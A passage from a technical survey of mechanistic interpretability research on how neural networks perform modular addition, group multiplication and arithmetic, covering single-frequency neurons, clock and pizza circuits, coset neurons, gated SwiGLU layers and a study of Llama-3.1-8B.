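For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the first term in the numerator is 2 ln 113 = 9.45, and the second is zero because 2 − 2ρ = 1. The denominator is ln 31.4 − 1 = 2.45, so the quotient is 3.86. Four frequencies should therefore give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained for this modulus had between three and five. Because the required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, a modulus ten times as large needs only two more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in transformers with moduli up to about 4,000 and feed-forward networks with moduli up to about 5,000, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely.

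The derivation is heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and it uses a rough form of Stirling's approximation that is poor for small m. Before Stirling's approximation is applied, the derivation gives a success probability of about 89% for four frequencies and about 56% for three.

It also assumes that every frequency contributes equally on every pair. This is true of the clock formula, but the pizza formula has fewer useful frequencies on some pairs than on others. The frequencies that trained networks use are also not quite random. In the runs for p = 91, networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4 as well.

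### Degree one or degree two?

McCracken and colleagues' description of first-layer neurons is mostly compatible with Nanda and colleagues', although *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, presents the two as disagreeing. McCracken and colleagues fitted the pre-activations, before ReLU, with waves of degree 1, meaning a wave in a plus a wave in b with no products. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, with polynomials of degree 2, which include products.

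We can calculate how well each fit should do on an ideal neuron whose pre-activation is cos α + cos β, where α and β are the shifted angles of a and b. A degree-1 fit reproduces the pre-activation exactly. After ReLU, the same waves account for only 74% of the variation, because the absolute-value half of ReLU contains none of them. Adding the products of two waves raises the figure to 98.6%, and this step from degree 1 to degree 2 is the multiplication. So a neuron that fits the first description perfectly also easily exceeds the 85% threshold used by Nanda and colleagues.

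A smaller disagreement is that the pre-activations in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues can't be purely of degree 1 at the two frequencies where attention already forms products.

In a diffusion model, the multiplication may happen before the feed-forward layer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a model that receives images of a and b and generates an image of their modular sum. The pre-activations of its feed-forward layer already contain the degree-2 terms, so an earlier part of the model must have formed them. The task alone therefore does not require the feed-forward neurons to multiply.

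### Does the shared scheme abolish the clock?

McCracken and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction between clock and pizza circuits, accepting that the two may compute the waves in very different ways. Their scheme describes both methods more coarsely. They compare it to breadth-first search, an algorithm that programmers can write with a queue or with a linked list.

The same group, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, later went further and argued that the two are a single mechanism. *On the geometry and topology of representations* concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

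If every neuron applies the same phase to a and to b, all the pre-activations at one frequency are combinations of two quantities, cos(ω_k·a) + cos(ω_k·b) and sin(ω_k·a) + sin(ω_k·b). These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the pizza algorithm, and they fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons keep all four coordinates of the points for a and b. The pairs (a, b) then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with a changing in one direction around it and b in the other.

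*On the geometry and topology of representations* tests this on the networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the clock and the pizza. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the pre-activations of a group of neurons that share a frequency, and the points formed a disc. In a network that concatenates the two embeddings, four components explained about 25% each, as a torus requires. Across hundreds of trained networks, the neurons' phases had nearly the same distribution with constant attention as with learned attention. These two distributions were closer to each other than to the distribution in a network that simply adds the embeddings.

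This is good evidence that the feed-forward neurons do much the same computation in both kinds of transformer. But it doesn't explain the difference that led Zhong and colleagues to separate them. With one circle left in its embedding, their constant-attention network failed at particular values of a − b, and the ordinary one didn't. A disc can't account for the ordinary network's success, because pairs that are opposite on the circle all land at the disc's centre, so the neurons give the same output for all of them. The most likely explanation is that attention contributes products that make up only a small part of the variation. A small part can matter, since in the network of Yip and colleagues a second wave with about 1% of the variance changed which formula fitted the logits better. Removing the last percent of the variation from the ordinary network's pre-activations and repeating the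 test with one circle would show whether this explanation is right.

The feed-forward layer seems to take the same nonlinear step in all these networks. The networks differ in how much of the multiplication attention has already done and in whether the inputs share a phase. The second difference matters, even though *On the geometry and topology of representations* calls the disc a linear projection of the torus and concludes that all the architectures use one family of shapes. The projection discards information, and the pairs it merges are the ones on which a single pizza circle fails.

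### Why training produces these neurons

If so many networks end up with single-frequency neurons, training presumably favours them. The theorems and experiments on this question use very different settings:

| Result | Nonlinear function | Width | Weight decay | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin (Morwani and colleagues) | Squaring | At least 4(p − 1) neurons | A limit on total weight size instead | All pairs |
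| Competition between frequencies (He and colleagues) | Squaring in the main proofs, ReLU in experiments | 512 neurons for p = 23 in the main experiment | Part of the explanation when pairs are held out | All pairs in the main experiment |
| Single-neuron counterexample | ReLU | One neuron | None | All pairs, prime p ≥ 5 |
| Noisy labels (Swaroop) | ReLU | 256 neurons for p = 97 | Strong | 30% of pairs, with up to 30% of their labels wrong |

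The margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues concerns the best possible network, whose neurons have one frequency each because this gives the correct answer the largest average lead for a limited amount of weight. Only the product term of a squaring neuron can contribute to that average lead, and its contribution at each frequency is proportional to the product of the heights of the incoming wave in a, the incoming wave in b, and the outgoing wave. If we divide a neuron's weights equally between two frequencies, keeping the sum of the squared heights fixed, each height falls by a factor of √2, so each product of three heights falls by a factor of about 2.8. The two products together give only 71% of the original lead.

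The width condition allows eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, or 448 in total for p = 113. An exact construction from differences of squares requires the same number. The theorem uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Its optimum uses every frequency, as do the feed-forward networks with one-hot inputs. The transformers use only a handful, even when they have more than enough neurons.

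To explain how training gets there, He and colleagues describe a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. A neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and training increases the correct answer's average lead. Since the lead at each frequency is a product of three heights, each height grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If the three heights are equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its square.

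Small initial differences therefore become large ones. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start at heights of 1.1 and 1, both with well-matched phases. By the time the first has reached 110, the second has reached only 10. A frequency with poorly matched phases grows more slowly, because it contributes less to the lead. He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the largest initial height and the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

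The pattern also appears with a composite modulus. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a network of 1,024 neurons that adds pairs of remainders, with the first remainder in each pair added mod 3 and the second mod 5. This is equivalent to addition mod 15. After training on every pair of inputs, each neuron had a single frequency.

He and colleagues find that when some pairs are held out, the network first memorises the training pairs through a disturbed version of this competition. On their account, the competition produces the waves, and weight decay then removes what is left of the other frequencies, which lets the network generalise.

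### When a neuron fails to become a wave

In August 2026, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* showed that a neuron's weights don't always approach a single frequency during training, even if the neuron is active on at least one pair at the start. The result is for a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on all pairs without weight decay.

The counterexample starts with a neuron that is active only on the pair (0, 0) and has a negative outgoing weight to that pair's answer, 0. The neuron makes the network's prediction for this pair worse, so training reduces its activity until its pre-activation reaches zero after a finite time. The neuron is then inactive on every pair, so training no longer changes it. Its incoming weights have one value for the number 0 and another for all other numbers. A single spike like this contains every frequency equally, so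 each has a share of 2/(p − 1), which is 1/2 for p = 5 and 1/56 for p = 113.

The result holds for all starting weights sufficiently close to the chosen ones. An appendix, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and the author reviewed, adds a case in which the neuron stays active but memorises a single entry of the addition table. The constructions depend on the region where ReLU is exactly flat, and the question remains open for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that is positive everywhere.

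The counterexample disproves the claim that a single frequency emerges with probability 1, but it shows little about how often training fails. Its main construction needs a neuron that is active on exactly one pair. With standard Gaussian starting weights and p = 113, the probability of this is below 10⁻⁶³. For each of the 112 other numbers, two weights must both be low, which has a probability of at most a quarter. For p = 5, the corresponding upper bound is about 10%. The result also does not contradict He and colleagues, because their main proofs use squaring, which has no flat region.

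The neurons in Swaroop's networks fell into two clear groups, one with strongly periodic incoming weights and one without. In the periodic group, the incoming and outgoing weights always had the same main frequency. Switching off the other group changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average, so a layer can add correctly even when some of its neurons lack this periodic structure. The networks had 256 neurons, well below the 384 that the margin theorem requires for p = 97, so the pattern can appear in networks narrower than the theorem requires.

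How strictly we define "single frequency" also matters. The incoming weights of Swaroop's periodic neurons approach a square wave. A perfect square wave has only 81% of its variance at its main frequency and the rest at odd multiples of it, so even an ideal neuron of this type would fail the counterexample's definition, which requires 100%.

Networks trained on noisy labels can learn the waves without learning to add reliably. With 10% of the training labels wrong, the networks got 55% of the unseen pairs right, and with 15% wrong they got 21%. Replacing the weights with ideal waves raised accuracy above 99% in both cases. The phase rule held for the periodic neurons at every noise level, although there were fewer of them at higher noise. Extraction also recovered much of the algorithm from networks that had only just memorised their training pairs and could not yet answer new ones. Single-frequency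 neurons can therefore be present long before the network answers new pairs correctly. In the account of He and colleagues, weight decay would then remove the memorised part. Wrong labels probably prevent this, since a network can fit them only by keeping what it has memorised.

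## How do networks multiply in other groups and operations?

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every other unchanged, as 0 does in addition, and every element needs an inverse that undoes it, as p − a undoes a. Researchers can train a network on the table of any finite group, just as they do with an addition table. In many groups, unlike in modular addition, the order of the two elements matters.

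The six ways of rearranging three cards form a small group of this kind. Let a be the shuffle that swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, let b be the shuffle that swaps the cards in places 2 and 3, and let ab mean b followed by a. Under ab, the card in place 1 stays there during b, and then a moves it to place 2. Under ba, a moves that card to place 2, and then b moves it to place 3, so ab and ba are different shuffles. Mathematicians call this group S₃ and the group of all 120 shuffles of five cards S₅.

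### Matrices in place of angles

A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). If we number the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, each swap in S₃ reflects the triangle and each cyclic shuffle rotates it by 120 degrees. A 2 × 2 matrix describes each of these movements. Matrices suit groups like S₃, where the order of multiplication matters, because matrix multiplication also depends on order.

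In modular addition, the matrix for the number a at frequency k is a rotation by the angle ω_k·a. Its first row is cos(ω_k·a), −sin(ω_k·a), and its second row is sin(ω_k·a), cos(ω_k·a). The first column of its product with the matrix for b contains the right-hand sides of the two angle-sum formulas, so the product is the rotation matrix for a + b, and matrix multiplication generalises this addition of angles to other groups.

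The method for scoring candidates also generalises. The rotation matrix for a + b − c has trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) 2cos(ω_k(a + b − c)). In any finite group, the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, is largest when the product is the identity matrix. This happens at c = ab, and only there if ρ gives each element a different matrix.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that when a network computes a group product, the embeddings look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the feed-forward layer multiplies them, and the last linear map computes the traces. For 4 × 4 matrices, the feed-forward layer would have to compute 64 products, four for each of the 16 entries, whereas one frequency of modular addition needs only four.

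### Do the neurons multiply matrices?

Their main network learned S₅ from 40% of its 14,400 pairs. It had separate embeddings for a and b, 128 ReLU neurons without biases, and no attention. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, meaning ones that do not split into smaller ones. One is the trivial representation, which assigns 1 to everything. The network used two of the other six: the sign representation, which assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

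Chughtai and colleagues found that the entries of these matrices explained almost everything in both embeddings. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and two were never active. The traces for the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' output that followed the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 of a network that gives every answer the same probability. Removing the parts that depended on a alone or b alone changed nothing.

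The entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons. Such a small share is consistent with a layer that multiplies, because ReLU neurons pass on much of their input unmultiplied. For an ideal neuron in modular addition, with equally high waves in a and in b, we can calculate that the wave in a + b accounts for 11% of the output's variation. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with and without attention, and the share for ρ(ab) was between 8% and 17% in every case.

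They also trained 50 networks on S₅ with different random seeds and concluded that the general algorithm recurs from network to network but the choice of representations is partly arbitrary. Most of the networks used the sign and standard representations, some used others, and none used the six-dimensional one.

All this evidence concerns the layer's inputs and outputs. The only multiplication by ReLU neurons that Chughtai and colleagues explain in detail is the easy case of 1 × 1 matrices. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then st = 1 − |s − t|, and two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value. Chughtai and colleagues do not explain how 119 neurons would multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

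### A coset neuron by hand

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on S₅ and on S₆, the 720 shuffles of six cards, and came to a different conclusion. They found that each of the two contributions to a neuron's pre-activation took only a few distinct values. All the shuffles that gave the same value belonged to one coset, a subgroup shifted by one element. In S₃, for example, the shuffles that leave the card in place 3 where it is form a subgroup, and one of its cosets contains the two shuffles that move a card from place 1 to place 3.

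We can build such a neuron for S₃ and let it test whether ab moves the card in place 1 to place 3. The shuffle b comes first and leaves the card in some intermediate place. The card ends in place 3 only if that is the place from which a carries a card to place 3. So we give the places 1, 2 and 3 the labels 2, 0 and −2, and set the weights as follows:

- the contribution from a is the label of the place from which a carries a card to place 3;
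- the contribution from b is minus the label of the place to which b carries the card in place 1.

The pre-activation is zero exactly when the two places match. For the two swaps above, a doesn't move the card in place 3, b doesn't move the card in place 1, and each contributes −2. The total is −4, so the card doesn't end in place 3. In the opposite order, place 2 is the intermediate place for both shuffles, both contributions are 0, and the card ends in place 3.

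ReLU turns the −4 into 0, however, so this neuron alone can't tell a mismatch of that sign from a match. It is active on 12 of the 36 pairs and silent on 24, of which only 12 are matches. Other neurons have to make up for the loss. We can use nine, one for each starting place and each final place. For ab, with a and b as before, their outputs are:

| | From place 1 | From place 2 | From place 3 |
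|---|---|---|---|
| To place 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| To place 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| To place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron lowers the score of every candidate that makes its move. The correct answer, which moves the cards from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, scores 0. The other five candidates score −2, −2, −4, −4 and −4.

The correct answer always gets the highest score. For any candidate, the three pre-activations involved add up to zero, because a contributes each of the three labels once and b contributes each once with a minus sign. If any of the three differs from zero, at least one must be positive, which lowers the candidate's score. Nine neurons therefore suffice for S₃, and 25 for S₅. In Stander and colleagues' S₅ example, the labels are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

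### The evidence for cosets

For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ or all 1,455 of S₆ for the best fit. Their measure adds up the variance within each coset and divides by the neuron's total variance, so it is zero if the neuron is constant on every coset. Across 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1. The vast majority scored below one millionth, far under that lenient threshold. When they removed the neurons at or above 1, accuracy didn't change in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and it fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

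They then changed the S₅ networks in ways for which the coset account makes predictions:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Embeddings of a and b exchanged | 1% | 4.76 |
| Signs of both contributions reversed | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sign of a's contribution reversed | 0% | 22.39 |
| ReLU replaced by the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

The hand-built network would respond similarly. Reversing both signs still gives zero for a match, but reversing only one makes the neuron compare one label with the negative of another. The absolute value helps because it is positive for both positive and negative mismatches.

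Stander and colleagues argue that this evidence favours cosets over matrix multiplication. They found no sign that the layer multiplies matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation. In their view, the weights match the entries of representation matrices only because functions that are constant on certain cosets are combinations of those entries. They also note that subgroups and irreducible representations do not match one to one. Circuits for the same subgroup of S₅ can concentrate on different representations from one training run to the next. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits, although they behave identically.

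Their point about the absolute value is weaker than they suggest. They count the lower loss as something the matrix account doesn't predict. But He and colleagues made the same replacement in a network for modular addition, where the neurons do supply products of waves, and its loss fell too. The result shows how the neurons work, which Chughtai and colleagues mostly left open.

### One account for both

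*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports a structure in the weights that both earlier papers had missed. The network uses a finite set of points that the matrices of a representation permute among themselves. For S₃, these can be the corners of the triangle, since every rotation or reflection in the group moves corners to corners. The team extracted a tetrahedron from networks trained on S₄ and an icosahedron from networks trained on A₅, the group of even shuffles of five cards. For the standard representation of S₅, the set consists of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

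Each neuron belongs to a pair of these points, r and s, and all pairs in a circuit share one direction d. Up to scaling, with a dot for the inner product of two vectors, its weights are:

- from a: r · ρ(a)d
- from b: −d · ρ(b)s
- to the candidate c: −r · ρ(c)s

The nine neurons for S₃ form a circuit of this kind, apart from a constant added to every score. The labels 2, 0 and −2 are the positions of the triangle's corners along a direction parallel to one side. It follows that the weights are combinations of the entries of ρ, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also follows that the weights take only a few values, one for each point, and that elements sharing a value form a coset, as Stander and colleagues found. With rotation matrices, all three weights become cosines, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, which is Gromov's rule.

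The circuit also shows in what sense the layer multiplies matrices. Let P(a) be the 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 wherever a moves a card from the column's place to the row's place, and zeros elsewhere. These matrices are also a representation of S₃. The nine outputs above are the entries of P(a)·E·P(b), where E is a fixed matrix with the rows (0, 2, 4), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). If the six off-diagonal entries of E were equal, the outputs would be a constant minus a multiple of P(a)P(b) = P(ab), and Chughtai and colleagues would be exactly right. Because those entries differ, the outputs contain other terms besides P(ab), which may be why the traces left 15% of the variation in the logits unexplained.

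Wu and colleagues tested their account with a compact proof, the standard Gross and colleagues had set for explanations. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the correct answer's lead over the others. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. Symmetry reduces the computation because the ideal logits depend on the elements a, b and c only through the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

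For S₅, the proof runs three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't use the two earlier explanations alone to guarantee any accuracy above zero in less time than trying every pair. The result goes further than the bounds of Yip and colleagues, which did not cover accuracy. But a threefold speedup is modest, and more than half of the networks did not get the 95% guarantee. Either those networks work somewhat differently or the bounds are too loose for them.

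### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Multiplication modulo a prime is also a group if we leave out 0, and it turns out to be addition under other names. For every prime p there is a number whose powers run through all the numbers from 1 to p − 1. For p = 7, one such number is 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

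Every nonzero number mod 7 is a power of 3, and the exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, mod 6. The result is 3, and the third power of 3 is 6 mod 7. Multiplying directly gives 20, which also leaves the remainder 6 when divided by 7.

An embedding can hold waves in the exponent as easily as waves in the number itself, because it is a lookup table. But someone who looks for waves in the number will not see them. Take the wave that alternates between 1 and −1 as the exponent goes up. On the numbers 1 to 6 in their usual order it has the values 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1. If we set it to zero at 0, it equals

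0.756·(sin(ω₁n) + sin(ω₂n) − sin(ω₃n))

for every number n, with ω_k = 2πk/7. Only three frequencies exist for p = 7, and all three are equally strong. A single wave in the exponent has turned into the densest possible spectrum.

Earlier studies had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication need all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) attributes this to the choice of basis. Nguyen trained a transformer on a·b mod 113, excluding 0, with the settings of Nanda and colleagues, and analysed it using waves in the number and waves in the exponent. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when a few dominate, was 0.071 for the number and 0.579 for the exponent, where frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency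 in the exponent, while none did for frequencies in the number.

Nguyen reports no ablations, and tuning to one frequency does not show that a neuron multiplies. There is still strong reason to think that these neurons do. The one-hot inputs only label the numbers, so learning this table is the same problem as learning addition mod 112 with the labels shuffled, and networks should learn the same methods for both. Nguyen found the sparse pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113, and for p = 113 in about 80% of the random seeds.

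### Multiplication without inverses

If we include 0 or use a composite modulus, the residues no longer form a group under multiplication. Modulo 15, for example, 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 both equal 12, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone. Since 12 is a multiple of 3, it has no inverse either, so a network can't use an inverse to score 12 as a candidate answer.

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) propose that networks use smaller groups inside the multiplication table. We can sort the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 6, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. In the class {2, 4}, 4 is the identity, since 4 · 2 = 2 and 4 · 4 = 4, and 2 is its own inverse, since 2 · 2 = 4. Modulo 15, 12 belongs to the class {3, 6, 9, 12}, where 6 is the identity and 3 is the inverse of 12. Every class is a group if no square larger than 1 divides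 the modulus. Modulo 4, the class {2} is not a group, because 2 · 2 = 0, which is outside the class.

On this account, the network first determines the class of the product and then uses the waves of that class. Chen and colleagues studied a transformer trained on the full table for 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, which has eight classes. In the five largest classes, between four and eight frequencies accounted for 94% to 99% of the variation in the embedding. They also compared the logits with the traces predicted from the local inverses. The fit ranged from an R² of 71.2%, when both inputs had true inverses, to 99.4% for a class with two members. These fits compare only candidates within the correct class, so they don't test how the network rules out the other seven classes.

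The evidence about the feed-forward layer is purely qualitative. When Chen and colleagues sorted the inputs by class, heat maps of the neurons' activations showed blocks that followed the classes, with finer periodic patterns inside them. They did not reconstruct what any neuron computes, and they describe all their evidence as correlational. They infer that the layer must combine the inputs because they consider it the only nonlinear part of the network, but attention is also nonlinear and formed some of the products in Nanda and colleagues' network. They attribute the selection of the class to attention, but a version without attention learned the table just as well and faster, so the feed-forward layer can apparently both select the class and combine the inputs.

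### Sums of more than two numbers

Adding more numbers at once keeps the group the same but makes the multiplication harder. The cosine of a sum of three angles expands into products of three waves each, and the cosine of a sum of k angles into products of k waves. Squaring is then no longer enough. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, study a layer whose neurons add one reading from each of k inputs and raise the result to the k-th power. For k = 3, four such neurons isolate a product:

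24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³

In general, one product of k readings takes 2^(k−1) neurons. The cosine and sine of the summed angle together contain 2^k products, so each frequency takes 2^(2k−1) neurons. With all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the total is 2^(2k−1)·(p − 1)/2. For p = 47 this gives:

| Inputs | Products per frequency | Neurons per product | Neurons in total |
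|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 736 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2,944 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 11,776 |

The width quadruples with each additional input. Li and colleagues prove that at this width the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues extends to k inputs. Every neuron again has a single frequency, every frequency appears, and each output phase is the sum of the k input phases.

This width is sufficient, but Li and colleagues say it may not be the smallest possible. A network that only has to rank the correct answer first can be narrower. The nine-neuron network for p = 7, for example, used three squaring neurons per frequency, while the theorem requires eight. Li and colleagues also trained a network with four inputs and p = 47 at exactly the theorem's width, 2,944 neurons, on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. Almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the neurons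 were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show what a narrower layer would do.

ReLU has another limitation when the number of inputs is odd. With three inputs, shifting the phase of every input wave by half a cycle flips the sign of the pre-activation. It also flips the sign of the desired output, which is a wave in the sum of the three angles. Only the odd part of the activation function can therefore produce that output, and the odd part of ReLU is x/2, which is linear and forms no products. So ReLU neurons whose inputs are pure waves need a bias to multiply three of them.

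The width grows steeply because a single layer does all the multiplication. A deeper network could add the numbers one at a time, with eight squaring neurons per frequency in each layer. For four inputs, that would take three layers and a total of 24 neurons per frequency, instead of 128.

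## How does a gated layer in a language model add two numbers?

The layers discussed so far apply a nonlinear function to one weighted sum per neuron, so they can form products only indirectly, through squares or absolute values. In many language models, each neuron of the feed-forward layer multiplies two weighted sums. Shazeer proposed the most common version, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it.

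### The product inside a gated neuron

The layer computes

(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)W_down,

where h is the list of numbers that the layer receives and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For a single neuron, W_gate gives one weighted sum of h, the gate reading g, and W_up gives another, the up reading u. The neuron's output is SiLU(g)·u, and W_down holds its outgoing weights.

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It equals x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1. SiLU(x) is therefore close to x when x is large and positive, and close to 0 when x is large and negative. *The Credibility Transformer* (2024) explains the original gated layer, which used σ alone as the gate, as a way to turn down less important inputs. That makes the gate sound like a volume control, but the algebra also contains a plain multiplication. Since σ(g) = ½ + ½tanh(g/2),

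SiLU(g)·u = gu/2 + (gu/2)·tanh(g/2).

The first term is half the product of the two readings. The second term is much smaller than the first when g is near zero and approaches its size when g is far from zero. At g = 0.2, the second term is a tenth as large as the first. It is 99% as large at g = 5, where it nearly doubles the output, and at g = −5, where it nearly cancels the first term.

The two terms correspond to the linear and absolute-value halves of ReLU, but here the up reading multiplies the linear half, giving the product of the gate and up readings.

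A second neuron can remove the extra term exactly. If we reverse the sign of all its incoming weights, g becomes −g and u becomes −u. The product gu stays the same, but the extra term changes sign, because g·tanh(g/2) has the same value for g and −g. Adding the two outputs gives

SiLU(g)·u + SiLU(−g)·(−u) = gu.

A simpler design, the bilinear layer, leaves out SiLU, so every neuron outputs gu. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that language models with bilinear layers reach the same loss as those with SwiGLU for the same training time, and a marginally higher loss for the same amount of data. This suggests that most of the benefit of a gated layer comes from the product. They also point out that swapping the two readings doesn't change a bilinear neuron's output. In a SwiGLU neuron, only the extra term depends on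 which reading goes through the gate.

### Two neurons for one wave

With neurons that output gu, the angle-sum formula becomes a wiring diagram. One neuron has g = cos(ω_k·a) and u = cos(ω_k·b), and an outgoing weight of 1. The other has g = sin(ω_k·a) and u = sin(ω_k·b), and an outgoing weight of −1. Together they give

cos(ω_k·a)·cos(ω_k·b) − sin(ω_k·a)·sin(ω_k·b) = cos(ω_k(a + b)).

Two more neurons give the sine, so each frequency takes four product neurons, or eight SwiGLU neurons in pairs with opposite signs.

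ReLU neurons have to cancel the unwanted waves across many phases, as in Gromov's construction, and the networks of Nanda and colleagues still had a small remnant of the wave in a − b. The two product neurons leave no unwanted waves, regardless of the layer's width.

This wiring works only if h stores the two numbers in different directions, because one reading must depend on a alone and the other on b alone. Suppose instead that the network adds two embeddings from the same table, so that h contains only the sums C = cos(ω_k·a) + cos(ω_k·b) and S = sin(ω_k·a) + sin(ω_k·b). A single product neuron can then take g = C + S and u = C − S and output C² − S². The hand-built network in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* needs many ReLU neurons to approximate this difference of squares. The product neuron's output contains no wave in a − b, and a linear path can subtract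 the waves that depend on only one input.

### Small networks with product neurons

*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* writes out a one-layer bilinear network for modular addition, in which each neuron multiplies a number it looks up for input a by one it looks up for input b. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) analyses how such a network learns when its weights are complex numbers. One neuron per frequency is then enough, because multiplying two complex waves adds their angles. The network learns the frequencies greedily, and each removes 1/p of the normalised squared error. The result applies to training on all p² pairs, so it doesn't cover generalisation.

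Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, trained networks with 64 neurons on 90% of the pairs for p = 97. They compared bilinear, SwiGLU and GeGLU layers (GeGLU uses a different smooth function in the gate) with layers that apply ReLU, tanh or σ to a single sum. For each candidate answer, they took the Fourier transform of its logit over all pairs and used entropy to measure how widely the power was spread. An exact addition table spreads its power evenly over 97 components, so its entropy is ln 97 = 4.57. The entropy was about 3.5 for the bilinear network and below 2.0 for the ReLU and σ networks. They found the same pattern for p = 113.

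A general method that uses few frequencies would also produce a low entropy, so the entropy doesn't establish Nema and colleagues' conclusion that the ReLU networks memorise a few isolated frequencies while the bilinear ones recover the true structure. If m equally strong frequencies make up a logit, its entropy is ln(2m), so 3.5 corresponds to about 17 frequencies and 2.0 to between three and four. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues answered unseen pairs correctly with three to five. Because Nema and colleagues measured the logits of whole networks, their results also can't show whether the gated neurons multiply waves in the way just described.

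### Where Llama-3.1-8B adds

The most detailed evidence about gated neurons comes from a study of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. In the three cyclic tasks, the number to add, which they call the offset, ranged up to two full cycles.

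| Task | Prompts | Accuracy | Without wrapping round | With wrapping round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Plain addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – |

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. This method looks for a few directions in h that carry one particular piece of information, such as the starting month. If certain directions carry the starting month, copying the values along them from a run on "six months after October" into a run on "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October. The search adjusts the directions until such swaps work as often as possible. For each task, they trained it on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others. They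 repeated this at every layer, with at most 16 directions out of 4,096.

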